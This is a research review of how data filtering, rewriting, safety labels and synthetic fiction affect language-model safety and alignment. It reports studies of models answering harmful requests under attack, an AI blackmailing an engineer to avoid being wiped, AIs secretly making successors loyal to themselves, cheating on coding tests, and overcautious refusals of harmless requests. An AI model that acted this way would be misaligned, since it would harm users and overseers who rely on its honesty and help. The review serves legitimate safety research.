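Even for ordinary arguments, the choice makes only a small difference on average. Across 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to make a message one-sided or two-sided, the typical correlation between a message's form and its persuasiveness was about 0.1, roughly the difference between persuading 55 people out of 100 and persuading 45. The form that did better on average also did worse in some situations, so an editor who adds a reply for the boy with the wallet would still need to test both versions on readers.

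## Filtering, rewriting and labelling a model's training text

A developer of language models can test the effect of editing by training two otherwise identical models, one on the original text and one on an edited version, and giving both the same test. A publisher cannot do this with children, because the same child cannot be raised twice, once on Shakespeare's *Othello* and once on Thomas Bowdler's version. Two research teams have made such comparisons between models, using filtered, rewritten and labelled text. Both got their best results with labels, but they disagree about whether rewriting makes a model safer.

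In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested their own method, which combines filtering, rewriting and labelling, on models of 1.7 billion parameters. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering and rewriting are not enough. They propose and test a method that inserts short safety judgments throughout the training text.

### How the three operations work

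A filter needs a score for every document. Maini and colleagues used a scale from 0, for text that suits any audience, including children, to 5, for hate speech or violent threats. A single "damn" or "hell" is enough for a 1, and a stereotype about a social group scores 3. Financial or medical advice without a disclaimer also scores above 0.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages in this way, and the researchers trained a small classifier on those scores. They then ran the classifier and a general language model over the whole collection and used the higher of the two scores for each page. This lets fewer harmful pages through but flags more harmless ones.

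Some of the models the researchers tried as scorers were too strict. One gave a 4 to a page about motorized sunglasses, apparently because the writer had joked about a glowing ball in the sky that sends out radiation. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, with "illegal activity" as the reason. The researchers chose different models for the scoring, but these examples show how a filter can remove harmless pages.

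Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, took the pages with scores of 1 to 3 and rewrote them for middle school pupils. A program picked a format at random for each page, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and a child. The model's instructions were to keep all the main ideas, to explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and to make every sentence harmless even out of context.

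The researchers needed several attempts to find instructions that worked. When they asked for a summary without explicit details, the model often skipped critical information. When they asked for an introductory disclaimer, the results were sometimes wordy and still left out important points. Asking for a script for a teacher to read aloud preserved more of the information. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

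The researchers had a model turn each of the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, into a conversation in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They then had these refusals turned into short educational articles, which they call moral education. Each article keeps little more than the original page's topic, so it is closer to a new text than to an edited one.

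To label the flagged pages, the researchers inserted a special warning marker at about 5 percent of positions, chosen at random. The model learns to predict the marker along with the words, so it assigns the marker a higher probability near harmful text. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure can use this probability to compare several possible continuations at each step. It discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow and keeps the most probable of the rest.

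*Beyond Safe Data* used a safety classifier to judge each text in stretches of up to a few hundred tokens, and inserted the verdict after each stretch. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. An unsafe verdict is followed by the signal that ends a text, so the model also learns to stop there. Each verdict comes after the passage it judges, just as Plutarch taught boys to judge a passage after reading it. A randomly placed marker may instead come before the sentence that prompted it.

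### Results for ordinary web text

Maini and colleagues compared different mixtures of pretraining text by pretraining models on them and then fine-tuning all the models on conversations, including examples of refusing harmful requests. After this fine-tuning, every model they tested refused almost all harmful requests, regardless of its pretraining text. The models differed only after a little further training on school mathematics problems. Harmless training like this often makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

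They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answered. The model trained on raw web text answered 38.8 percent. The model trained only on the safest pages, those scored 0, did worse, at 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten pages to the safest ones lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding the moral education articles lowered it to 20.0 percent.

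Maini and colleagues explain the poor result for the safest pages by saying that a model does not learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. But a page could score a 3 for briefly mentioning weapons, crime or self-harm, so the filter probably removed many pages that condemned or warned against these things. Losing those pages may have contributed more to the poor result than losing the harmful material did.

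They also write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their own figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. Moral education came last, when there was less left to improve, so it might have done more on its own. The refusals had an advantage because they gave the model practice in almost exactly the situation used in the test. The rewritten pages looked much less like the test, which makes their effect more interesting.

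Adding the warning markers brought the rate down to about 8 percent. A model that had ordinary pretraining, with the markers added only in fine-tuning, answered about 30 percent. This suggests that the markers work better when introduced early, but that model also wasn't pretrained on the rewritten pages and the refusals, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the benefit may also come from the search procedure, since Li and colleagues describe the markers as much less effective without it.

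The edits did little harm to the models' general ability. Across nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.8 percent for raw text, 42.7 for the safest pages alone, 43.5 with rewriting and 42.9 with everything except the markers. The score on trivia questions fell slightly, from 35.2 to 33.3 percent, as one would expect if the rewriting had lost some facts.

The two teams report different results for how the finished model handled ordinary requests. Maini and colleagues tested it on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no increase in needless refusals. Li and colleagues found that it refused to help with an advertisement for diapers and to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, the latter on the grounds that it would be culturally inappropriate. On 300 everyday requests, they rated 88.66 percent of its answers as helpful, compared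 with 93.67 percent for their own model, which was trained on filtered text without judgments.

### The Duluth postcard

Maini and colleagues print one of their rewritten pages next to its source, so readers can check what the model did. The source page comes from an online picture gallery. Its caption describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which shows two of the three Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground. The caption adds that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is clutter, such as an invitation to post a comment.

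In the new version, a child has seen an old postcard of "some people hanging from trees" and asks a parent about it. The parent calls it a sad picture from a time when some people did very hurtful things to others, called lynchings. When the child asks why anyone would do that, the parent says it is complex but often has to do with racism and a lack of understanding.

The printed part of the conversation omits nearly every fact in the caption, including the place (Duluth, Minnesota), the year (1920) and the number of victims. It mentions racism but not that the victims were Black. It refers to people doing "hurtful things" without saying that anyone was killed. The conversation continues beyond the printed part, so some of these facts could appear later, but a child who heard only this much would know that lynching was bad and have little idea what it was.

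The most serious loss is the sentence about souvenirs. The postcard is still there, but the child never learns that people bought such cards for pleasure. That fact shows how widely people accepted these murders, and it makes a stronger moral point than anything the parent says. New York's exam editors weakened Chekhov's story in a similar way by cutting the strip search.

The model invented the trees. The caption says only that two of the victims are "still hanging", and the mob in Duluth actually hanged the three men from a light pole in the middle of the city. The model probably added trees because they are common in accounts of lynchings. A language model fills gaps with whatever usually comes next, and the instructions to turn a short caption into a long conversation left many gaps.

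The instructions may also explain the vagueness. They required every sentence to be harmless in isolation, much as Bowdler judged each line by its own words. The sentence "Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs" does no harm on a page about the history of lynching, but it is hard to rewrite so that it is harmless in isolation.

Even so, the conversation is coherent. The model replaced the whole page, as Nahum Tate replaced most of *King Lear*, so no old text remained for the new text to contradict. A reader with only the conversation would have no reason to doubt the detail about the trees. That one false detail will hardly affect a model that has read other accounts of Duluth, but a habit of calling killings hurtful things, repeated over billions of tokens, could affect it more.

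### An artificial medical world

It is hard to say exactly which sentences on the real web are harmful, so Li and colleagues invented an artificial world where this is easy. It contains 10,000 drugs with made-up names such as glynervoxil, and 1,500 outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. A sentence can go from a drug to its outcome, as in "drug B leads to heart failure", or from an outcome back to a drug, as in "heart failure can be caused by drug B".

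The researchers counted a sentence as harmful only if it started from an unsafe outcome and named a drug that produces it, since a poisoner could use such a sentence. They did not count sentences that started from a drug and named an unsafe outcome, because patients and doctors need to know what harm a drug may do.

The researchers pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such sentences, edited in different ways, and then trained the models to refuse harmful questions. They measured how often each model could still be made to give the correct harmful answer, first under attack and then after some harmless further training.

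One filter removed every harmful sentence, but the model trained on the remaining text still gave the harmful answer in 30.60 percent of cases under attack and in 43.20 percent after the further training. The remaining text included the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, and the model had learned from the sentences about safe outcomes how to infer a cause from its effect. It could combine the two to infer the fact that the filter had removed.

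Rewriting did worse. The researchers put each harmful sentence into a fixed template that described the unsafe outcome as dangerous, and the rates were 43.00 percent under attack and 62.00 percent after further training. Such a warning does not keep a model from learning to connect the drug with the outcome if both still appear in the same sentence.

A stricter filter removed every sentence that mentioned an unsafe outcome at all. Both attack rates fell almost to zero, but general accuracy dropped from 73.46 to 53.89 percent. Part of this drop follows from how Li and colleagues measured accuracy. Their test included questions about which harmful effects a drug has, and the strict filter had removed the answers. If those questions made up a third of the test, and the model lost all of them but did as well as before on the rest, its score would be

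73.46 × 2/3 ≈ 49 percent

The actual score was a little higher, so the model may have been about as good as before on everything it had been allowed to read. The loss would still matter in practice, because a medical assistant needs to be able to warn patients about heart failure.

The inserted judgments did best overall. This treatment used the same text as the first filter and added a judgment after each stretch. The rates were 7.60 percent under attack and 2.20 percent after further training, and general accuracy was 75.00 percent. The written results give no attack rates for the model trained on unedited text, which appears only in a chart, so these figures show how much risk each treatment left but not how much it removed.

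The 2.20 percent comes from a model whose further training repeated a few of the earlier examples with judgments, as a reminder. If the filtered model did not get a similar reminder, comparing the 2.20 percent with its 43.20 percent is unfair. A better comparison is with a model that got the same reminder but was trained on the judgments only in fine-tuning. Its rate was 33.00 percent, which is good evidence that including judgments in pretraining helped.

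### The same judgments on real text

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared three models under several attacks. The baseline model's pretraining text had been filtered, and its fine-tuning included ordinary safety examples. In the test where it did worst, it gave harmful answers to 65.15 percent of requests, compared with 60.91 percent for the model from *Safety Pretraining*, which used filtering and rewriting, and 6.36 percent for the model with judgments.

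Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. When the judgments appeared only in pretraining, the rate was 57.58 percent, hardly better than with no judgments. When they appeared only in fine-tuning, it was 18.18 percent, and when they appeared in both stages, it was 6.36 percent. A model that has read thousands of judgments apparently does not start judging its own answers unless it is also fine-tuned on answers that contain judgments.

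The habit was also easy to lose. After further training on plain mathematics problems, the model with judgments answered 41.42 percent of harmful requests, compared with 17.17 percent for the untreated model. When the researchers put judgments into the mathematics problems too, the rate for the model with judgments fell to 0.75 percent. Mixing in 200 of the earlier fine-tuning examples brought that rate to zero, but it also brought the untreated model's rate down to 0.50 percent.

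A company can require such reminders whenever a customer trains its model further if it keeps the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to make the judgments harder to forget by adding a short hint to each one about what came next in the text. The hints helped against other attacks, but after plain mathematics training the rate still rose to 33.50 percent.

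### Why the studies disagree about rewriting

Rewriting lowered the attack rate in *Safety Pretraining* but did worse than filtering in the artificial medical world. The models in *Safety Pretraining* had 1.7 billion parameters, against 135 million in the medical world, and were trained on ordinary web pages on every subject. A small model trained only on sentences about drugs has no wider understanding of harm to connect a warning to.

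The two teams also mean different things by rewriting. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn the milder pages into new texts, in many formats, that explained why something was wrong. They turned the worst pages into refusals. Li and colleagues applied a template to the harmful sentences themselves. The Duluth conversation left out so many facts that a reader could learn little about the event, whereas a templated sentence about a drug may still contain all the information a poisoner needs. A freer rewriting in the medical world might have removed the drug's name, but then it would have worked much like the filter.

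The tests also differed. In the medical world, an attack succeeded only if the model named the right drug, so the test measured knowledge. On the web requests, a model could fail by writing something harmful without knowing any rare facts, so the test mostly measured willingness. This difference would also explain why the results on strict filtering disagreed. Removing everything connected with harm brought the attack rates in the medical world close to zero, because the models no longer knew the answers. The same approach raised the rate for web text to 43.8 percent, because a model does not need special knowledge to go along with a bad request.

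The teams also graded answers by different standards. Maini and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it was unambiguous and more than minimal. Li and colleagues also counted vague and very short answers, along with any sign that the model was willing to help. By their standard, and with different requests, the model from *Safety Pretraining* answered 56.00 percent after mathematics training. The figures therefore cannot be compared across the two studies, only within each.

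The web study shows that adding explanatory rewrites can make a model less likely to do harm, but in the medical study a model still learned dangerous facts when the rewrites kept them. Neither result settles whether rewriting is a good idea in general.

### Filtering for ignorance

The difference between knowledge and willingness matters most for dangerous facts, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer may want the model not to learn these facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the relevant biology.

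Their filter had two steps. A program first passed every document that contained fewer than two words from a list of technical terms. This took very little computation and cleared more than 90 percent of the documents. A classifier could then sort the rest into those to keep and those to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the first step had not cleared, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

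The researchers tested the models with questions on related but fairly harmless biology. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on other subjects. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, the filtered models still showed much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Safety measures added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, whereas the effect of filtering lasted for 10,000 steps.

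The strict filter in the medical world also produced ignorance, but the model lost a much larger share of its knowledge. Dangerous biology takes up a small part of the web, and a model can lose it and still know history, law and most of medicine. The medical world consists entirely of drugs and their effects, so a filter cannot remove the harmful effects without removing much of what there is to know.

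O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to help with harmful requests, which can arise from almost any text. This explanation fits the results of all three studies. It also gives some reason to doubt that filtering out discussion of AI would work, since that is meant to change how a model behaves.

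The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to train it further. This overstates the results, because the filtered models did learn something from the further training.

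Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering, later worried in a forum post that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" (O'Brien, 2026). In 2025 he had thought that supplying a model with dangerous documents would add little, because anyone who had the documents could read them. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were helping him a great deal with programming, which he already knew how to do, and he no longer found that argument convincing. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for models that anyone can download.

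Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes filtering more than once. A developer would train a model on filtered text, use that model to filter the text again, and train another model on what is left. If each round removes a share p of the harmful documents that remain, then after n rounds the share still there is

(1 − p)^n

Later rounds would probably catch a smaller share of what remains, because earlier rounds catch the easy cases. But if the first round catches 80 percent and the second catches half of the rest, only a tenth is left.

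Nobody has yet shown that the second model would be a good judge. It might fail to recognize harmful text because it had seen so little of it. Young thinks openly harmful text would stand out more to a model trained on encyclopedias and textbooks. The 43.8 percent figure for the safest web pages is weak evidence against this view, but that test measured whether a model would answer a harmful request, not whether it could recognize one.

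Young sees a bigger problem in documents that are harmless on their own. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics guide could each pass every round of filtering and still be dangerous together. Repeated filtering might hide the danger, because someone checking the final collection would find nothing wrong with any single document. The medical world contained this problem on a small scale, and a filter that worked perfectly on each sentence did not solve it.

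Besides keeping dangerous knowledge from their models, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching them falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice. The other changed the text drastically and kept returning to high school cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last part of pretraining and expected the models to be even less able to answer the test questions.

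The false documents gave no clear advantage over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right on the original version of the test.

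They also suspect that the false facts were inconsistent with one another. Claude rewrote each document separately, so a virus could have one invented property in one paper and a different one in the next. Matthew contradicted himself about Herod within a few verses, even though he had the whole story in front of him. A model that rewrites thousands of papers one at a time, without a record of its earlier changes, is unlikely to keep the false facts consistent across all of them.

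## Writing new stories for models instead of editing old ones

A model that writes a new story does not have to keep it consistent with an old one. This is a great advantage in science fiction, where the plot often depends on a machine's crime. In *2001*, HAL kills most of the crew, and the surviving astronaut disconnects it. If an editor made HAL obedient, the crew would survive and the astronaut would have no reason to disconnect it, so the editor would have to invent most of the voyage. Thomas Bowdler had the same trouble editing *Measure for Measure*.

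Adding new text is also easier than replacing old text, because a version of *2001* with an obedient HAL would have to compete with every copy and summary of the original. And few old stories show the conduct that developers want. Dearnaley points out in *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction* (2024) that a well-behaved AI would be far more selfless than real people. No such superhuman machine exists yet, so fiction is the obvious source of examples.

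### Good examples against bad ones

Tice and colleagues pretrained several versions of one model, varying mainly the text about AI in the training data. Each version then answered 4,174 questions, each a dilemma with a good and a bad action to choose between. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action.

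Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook about the risks of AI. For each of the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries. One version of the model was trained on the good examples and another on the bad ones, which made up about 1 percent of each version's training text. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so Tice and colleagues could use those to test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

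| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the rates when the instructions described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

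Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, even though the model trained on them was also trained on all the usual text about rogue machines. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on filtered text had learned almost nothing about how an AI should act when much is at stake. By contrast, many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and then rejects it, as the boy with the wallet does when he answers his friend's argument.

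Filtering added little to the effect of the good examples. A model with both treatments had a rate of 4 percent before post-training and 7 percent after, compared with 9 percent at both stages for a model with the good examples alone. On these questions, at least, a developer could leave the old science fiction in the training data.

Most of the benefit of the good examples survived post-training, which was identical for every version. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to suppress. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 42 or 43 percent, well above the 34 percent for ordinary text. Adding good examples at the very end worked as well as adding them early, giving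 the same final rate of 9 percent with about a tenth as much text.

These effects are large, but the test favoured them. The article questions closely resembled the documents, and the textbook questions had the same two-choice format and came from the same question writer. Picking the right letter shows that a model can predict what a good AI would do, which is easier than doing it. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. Training on the good examples also slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent.

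### Huckleberry Finn and the helpful machine

The documents in the main experiment were short and mostly about the AI's decision. Tice and colleagues also tried long stories from a project called Hyperstition AI. "Hyperstition" is the idea that a story can help bring about what it describes.

*Silicon Morality Plays*, by Aaron Silverbook, describes a project that used AI to write 5,000 novels based on existing plots. In its version of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a supportive AI companion that never turns evil. The models worked from plot summaries and did not edit the original sentences, so the novels are retellings, like the Lambs' *Tales from Shakespeare*. For about 2,000 of them, Silverbook had models summarize popular fiction in the public domain. That process was unreliable, so he took the other 3,000 plots from an existing collection of summaries.

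He borrowed old plots because models writing fiction were bad at ending stories at the right point, and they lost track of which questions a story had raised and which it had answered. A ready-made beginning, middle and end helped with this. Readers of a popular blog also sent in about two hundred plots of their own, but most gave the models too little guidance. One commenter doubted that recycling plots was the best method, but thought it undeniably took the fewest resources of any effective method.

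The project then produced about 40,000 new stories of roughly 10,000 words each, about angelic beings who always help humanity. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The project aimed to give a model a character with no bad reputation. A developer could train a model on the stories and then tell the model it is one of these beings.

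Writing new stories did not remove the need for villains. According to *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's second report, a story against racism seemed to need a very racist man, and a story about preventing human extinction seemed to need a "Doctor Apocalypse". The project found ways to avoid such villains only some of the time.

Tice and colleagues added 5,219 of the retold novels to one model's training data and 28,872 of the angel stories to another's. Both sets of stories did much worse than the short, dense documents. The angel stories lowered the misalignment rate when the model was told to act as one of the beings, but only in comparison with the model trained on ordinary text. Text about AI had also been filtered out of the story models' training data, so the filtering may explain part of the reduction.

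Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. Most of a long story is about scenery, plot and other characters, so a model learns less about the AI from each page. The dense documents also resembled the test questions, while the stories mostly did not. And a model of 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply a lesson from one setting, such as a raft on the Mississippi, to a dilemma in a very different one, such as a data centre. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

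Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character. He suspects his stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training, and he proposes trying something closer to *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers.

Other projects have asked people to write. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* announced a competition with $5,000 in prizes for hopeful writing about AI that protects animals and other sentient beings, and the organizers wanted to offer this writing to AI companies. *Selected Stories*, from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, makes the six winning entries of the Hyperstition for Good contest available for training. These six stories may be better written than Silverbook's thousands, but they are a tiny amount of text compared with the roughly 15 million documents that Tice and colleagues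 used.

### Anthropic's short stories

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In its blackmail test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude took this for the opening of a dramatic story, and they responded with stories in which an AI behaves well.

A model that had only been pretrained wrote the first set of stories. Each prompt gave it Anthropic's description of Claude's values, followed by the title of a story that Claude had supposedly written about a superintelligent AI. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other crimes in the tests, but training on 14 million tokens of them clearly reduced misconduct.

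A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, was meant to show good mental health. In them, characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes the characters' thoughts and the reasons for their decisions. Kutasov and colleagues added these stories to a larger collection of documents about Claude's constitution, which reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. A large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

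The stories may not account for all of that improvement. Blackmail also became rarer as the collection of documents grew, so any extra text about a well-behaved AI might have helped somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a comparison that replaced the stories with 30 million tokens of other documents. They are also unsure whether the psychological themes mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

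The stories were openly fictional, so they did not depend on Claude mistaking them for fact. One commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* also favours telling models that such stories are synthetic.

Length could explain part of the difference from the results with novels. Anthropic's later stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and the retold novels about 169,000, so whole chapters of a novel might pass before the AI had a decision to make. But Anthropic also used larger models, combined the stories with documents about the constitution, and tested the result differently, so it is too early to conclude that only short stories work.

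### Reasons, and answers rewritten from start to finish

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means but declines. The situations were very similar to those in the tests, yet the average misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new answers with extra instructions encouraging the assistant to think about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined, but was more likely to explain why. In one example, it says that changing performance data would be falsifying records and decides to object openly to an unfair rule. Training on the best set of these answers cut misconduct to about 3 percent. An editor who corrects what a character does without including the reasons may therefore lose much of the benefit.

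In another set of examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, wants to let automatic defences act without waiting for human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a wider assessment.

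The best evidence for editing comes from how this advice was produced. Claude drafted a question, revised it, and drafted an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. With all these steps, the misconduct rate was about 1 percent. When Claude didn't revise the question, the rate was 2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When it didn't rewrite the answer, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than the 22 percent for Claude before any of this training.

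Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports a similar experience with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers recommend saving the most expensive model for criticizing and rewriting the drafts. They found that even a bad draft could produce a better result than a single attempt, provided the model was free to rewrite everything. This is a practical judgment, since they did not test most of their recommendations separately.

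Both companies edited drafts that a model had just written, so the editor had no admired original to preserve and could replace every sentence. This is much closer to Nahum Tate's treatment of *King Lear* than to Thomas Bowdler's. The companies' results suggest that revising a whole text can turn weak training material into good material, but they do not show that changing a few passages of an old novel would do the same.

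New texts can also have a fault that appears only when someone reads many of them together. Google DeepMind's early documents often included a character who criticizes Gemini and then suddenly realizes that Gemini was right. The researchers call this a "conversion arc" and now tell their models to avoid it, along with "propaganda", meaning generic praise of the AI with too little detail to support it. In another early set, the assistant asked a clarifying question whenever a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the user wanted to know what 1 + 1 was. Checking the examples one by one would not have caught this, because the fault was in the proportions of the whole collection.

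### Where the effect stopped

OpenAI used the documents from Tice and colleagues to test whether the effect would last in a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained one version on about 230,000 documents with good examples (340 million tokens), another on the same number with bad examples, and the third on neither. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

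On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the good examples helped and the bad ones did harm, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the good action much more often than the original models had.

The effect largely disappeared in ordinary conversation. On five of seven tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, which fits Anthropic's results, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither.

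OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misconduct may make a model more alert to it, however the stories end. If so, the improvement in conversation came mostly from the documents' subject rather than from the good behavior they showed.

All three models had about the same average scores on tests where they had to carry out tasks. The tests included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The good examples therefore affected answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but had little effect on average scores when the models had to act.

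Anthropic reported that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this does not contradict OpenAI's result. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. Anthropic's documents also described one character in detail, whereas those OpenAI used were about many AIs.

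OpenAI's researchers call their results preliminary. They used only one set of documents, and they note that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents might have a more lasting effect if a model were trained on them earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which left existing documents in place and inserted short moral reflections into about a tenth of them, gives some support for starting early. In its larger model, including reflections from the beginning of pretraining improved choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than adding them only at the end. Late reflections were at least as good for resisting harmful requests. But the models had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether starting early makes the effects more lasting.

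*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* shows that a small amount of contrary training can undo much of what a model learned from new documents. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones in which the right answer was the cheapest crew and not the charter's choice. The rate fell to 13 percent, although the model's answers to questions about the charter were still favorable.

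The setting is simple and much less varied than real training. Still, the new documents mainly influenced how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, and a few clear examples outweighed the documents. A developer would have to check the later training as carefully as the stories.

### Patched stories and new ones on the same subject

No published study appears to compare patched versions of existing stories with new stories of equal length on the same subject. The closest is a test by Tice and colleagues of retold novels and angel stories, but the two sets differed in both size and subject. The novels came to 881 million tokens and were about AI companions, while the angel stories came to 346 million and were about invented beings. Neither set contained old texts with only a few changes. Maini and colleagues compared raw and rewritten web pages in *Safety Pretraining*, but not stories.

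Edited stories may do worse than new ones because an editor who corrects a villain's words and deeds can leave hints of villainy in the narration, and models can learn from such hints. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, characters give good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggests that they dislike the work. One character's fingers stop mid-keystroke when a colleague mentions spreadsheets. An assistant trained on these stories was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Similarly, if an editor gave HAL kinder lines but kept the sinister descriptions of its red eye, a model might learn from the descriptions.

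A few harmful stories that an editor misses could also affect how a model behaves. In another of the experiments, 100 stories out of 6,000 showed a helpful person who gives harmful advice after an insult. An assistant trained on the whole set gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Someone who tested the assistant only with polite questions would have missed the problem. New stories can contain the same faults, but their writer does not start with a harmful character who has to be edited out.

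Edited stories might also have an advantage, because a good old story already has a plot that works and characters worth reading about, both of which Silverbook's models had trouble inventing. Without a direct test, it is hard to say which consideration matters more.

A researcher could run that test with a few thousand old stories about machines that do harm. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", for example, an inventor beats his chess-playing machine, and it strangles him. A model could produce several versions of each story:

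- a patched story, in which the machine accepts defeat and Bierce's other sentences stay unless they depend on the murder
- a full rewrite, in which the plot stays the same up to the last move but the model may change every sentence
- a new story of the same length about a machine that loses to its maker and accepts it

The machine should make the same decision for the same reasons in every version, and each version should spend about the same number of words on its behavior. Otherwise one version could do better just because it says more about that behavior, as may have happened with the novels.

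The researcher would train a separate copy of the same model on each set of stories and then give every copy identical post-training. Two more copies, one trained on the original stories and one on unrelated fiction, would help show the effects of the changes and of extra training in general. The experiment would also be worth repeating on a model whose pretraining text left out the originals, because a model already trained on Bierce's ending might learn less from a corrected one. The tests should include tasks in which the model can act, since OpenAI's results suggest that scores on multiple-choice questions are too easy to improve.

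The number of test situations depends on the difference the researcher hopes to find. Suppose that patched stories lead to misconduct in 20 percent of situations and new ones in 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance, each model would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

situations. That is easy to arrange, but it covers only the chance variation between situations. Two copies trained on the same stories can also turn out differently, so the researcher should train several copies on each set.

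Human readers could mark the contradictions in a sample of the patched stories before training. The researcher could then train one model on patched stories with contradictions and another on equally long patched stories without any. If only the consistent stories worked as well as new ones, careless editing would be the problem. If even the consistent stories did worse than new ones, the cause would be something else in the old texts, perhaps the sinister descriptions.

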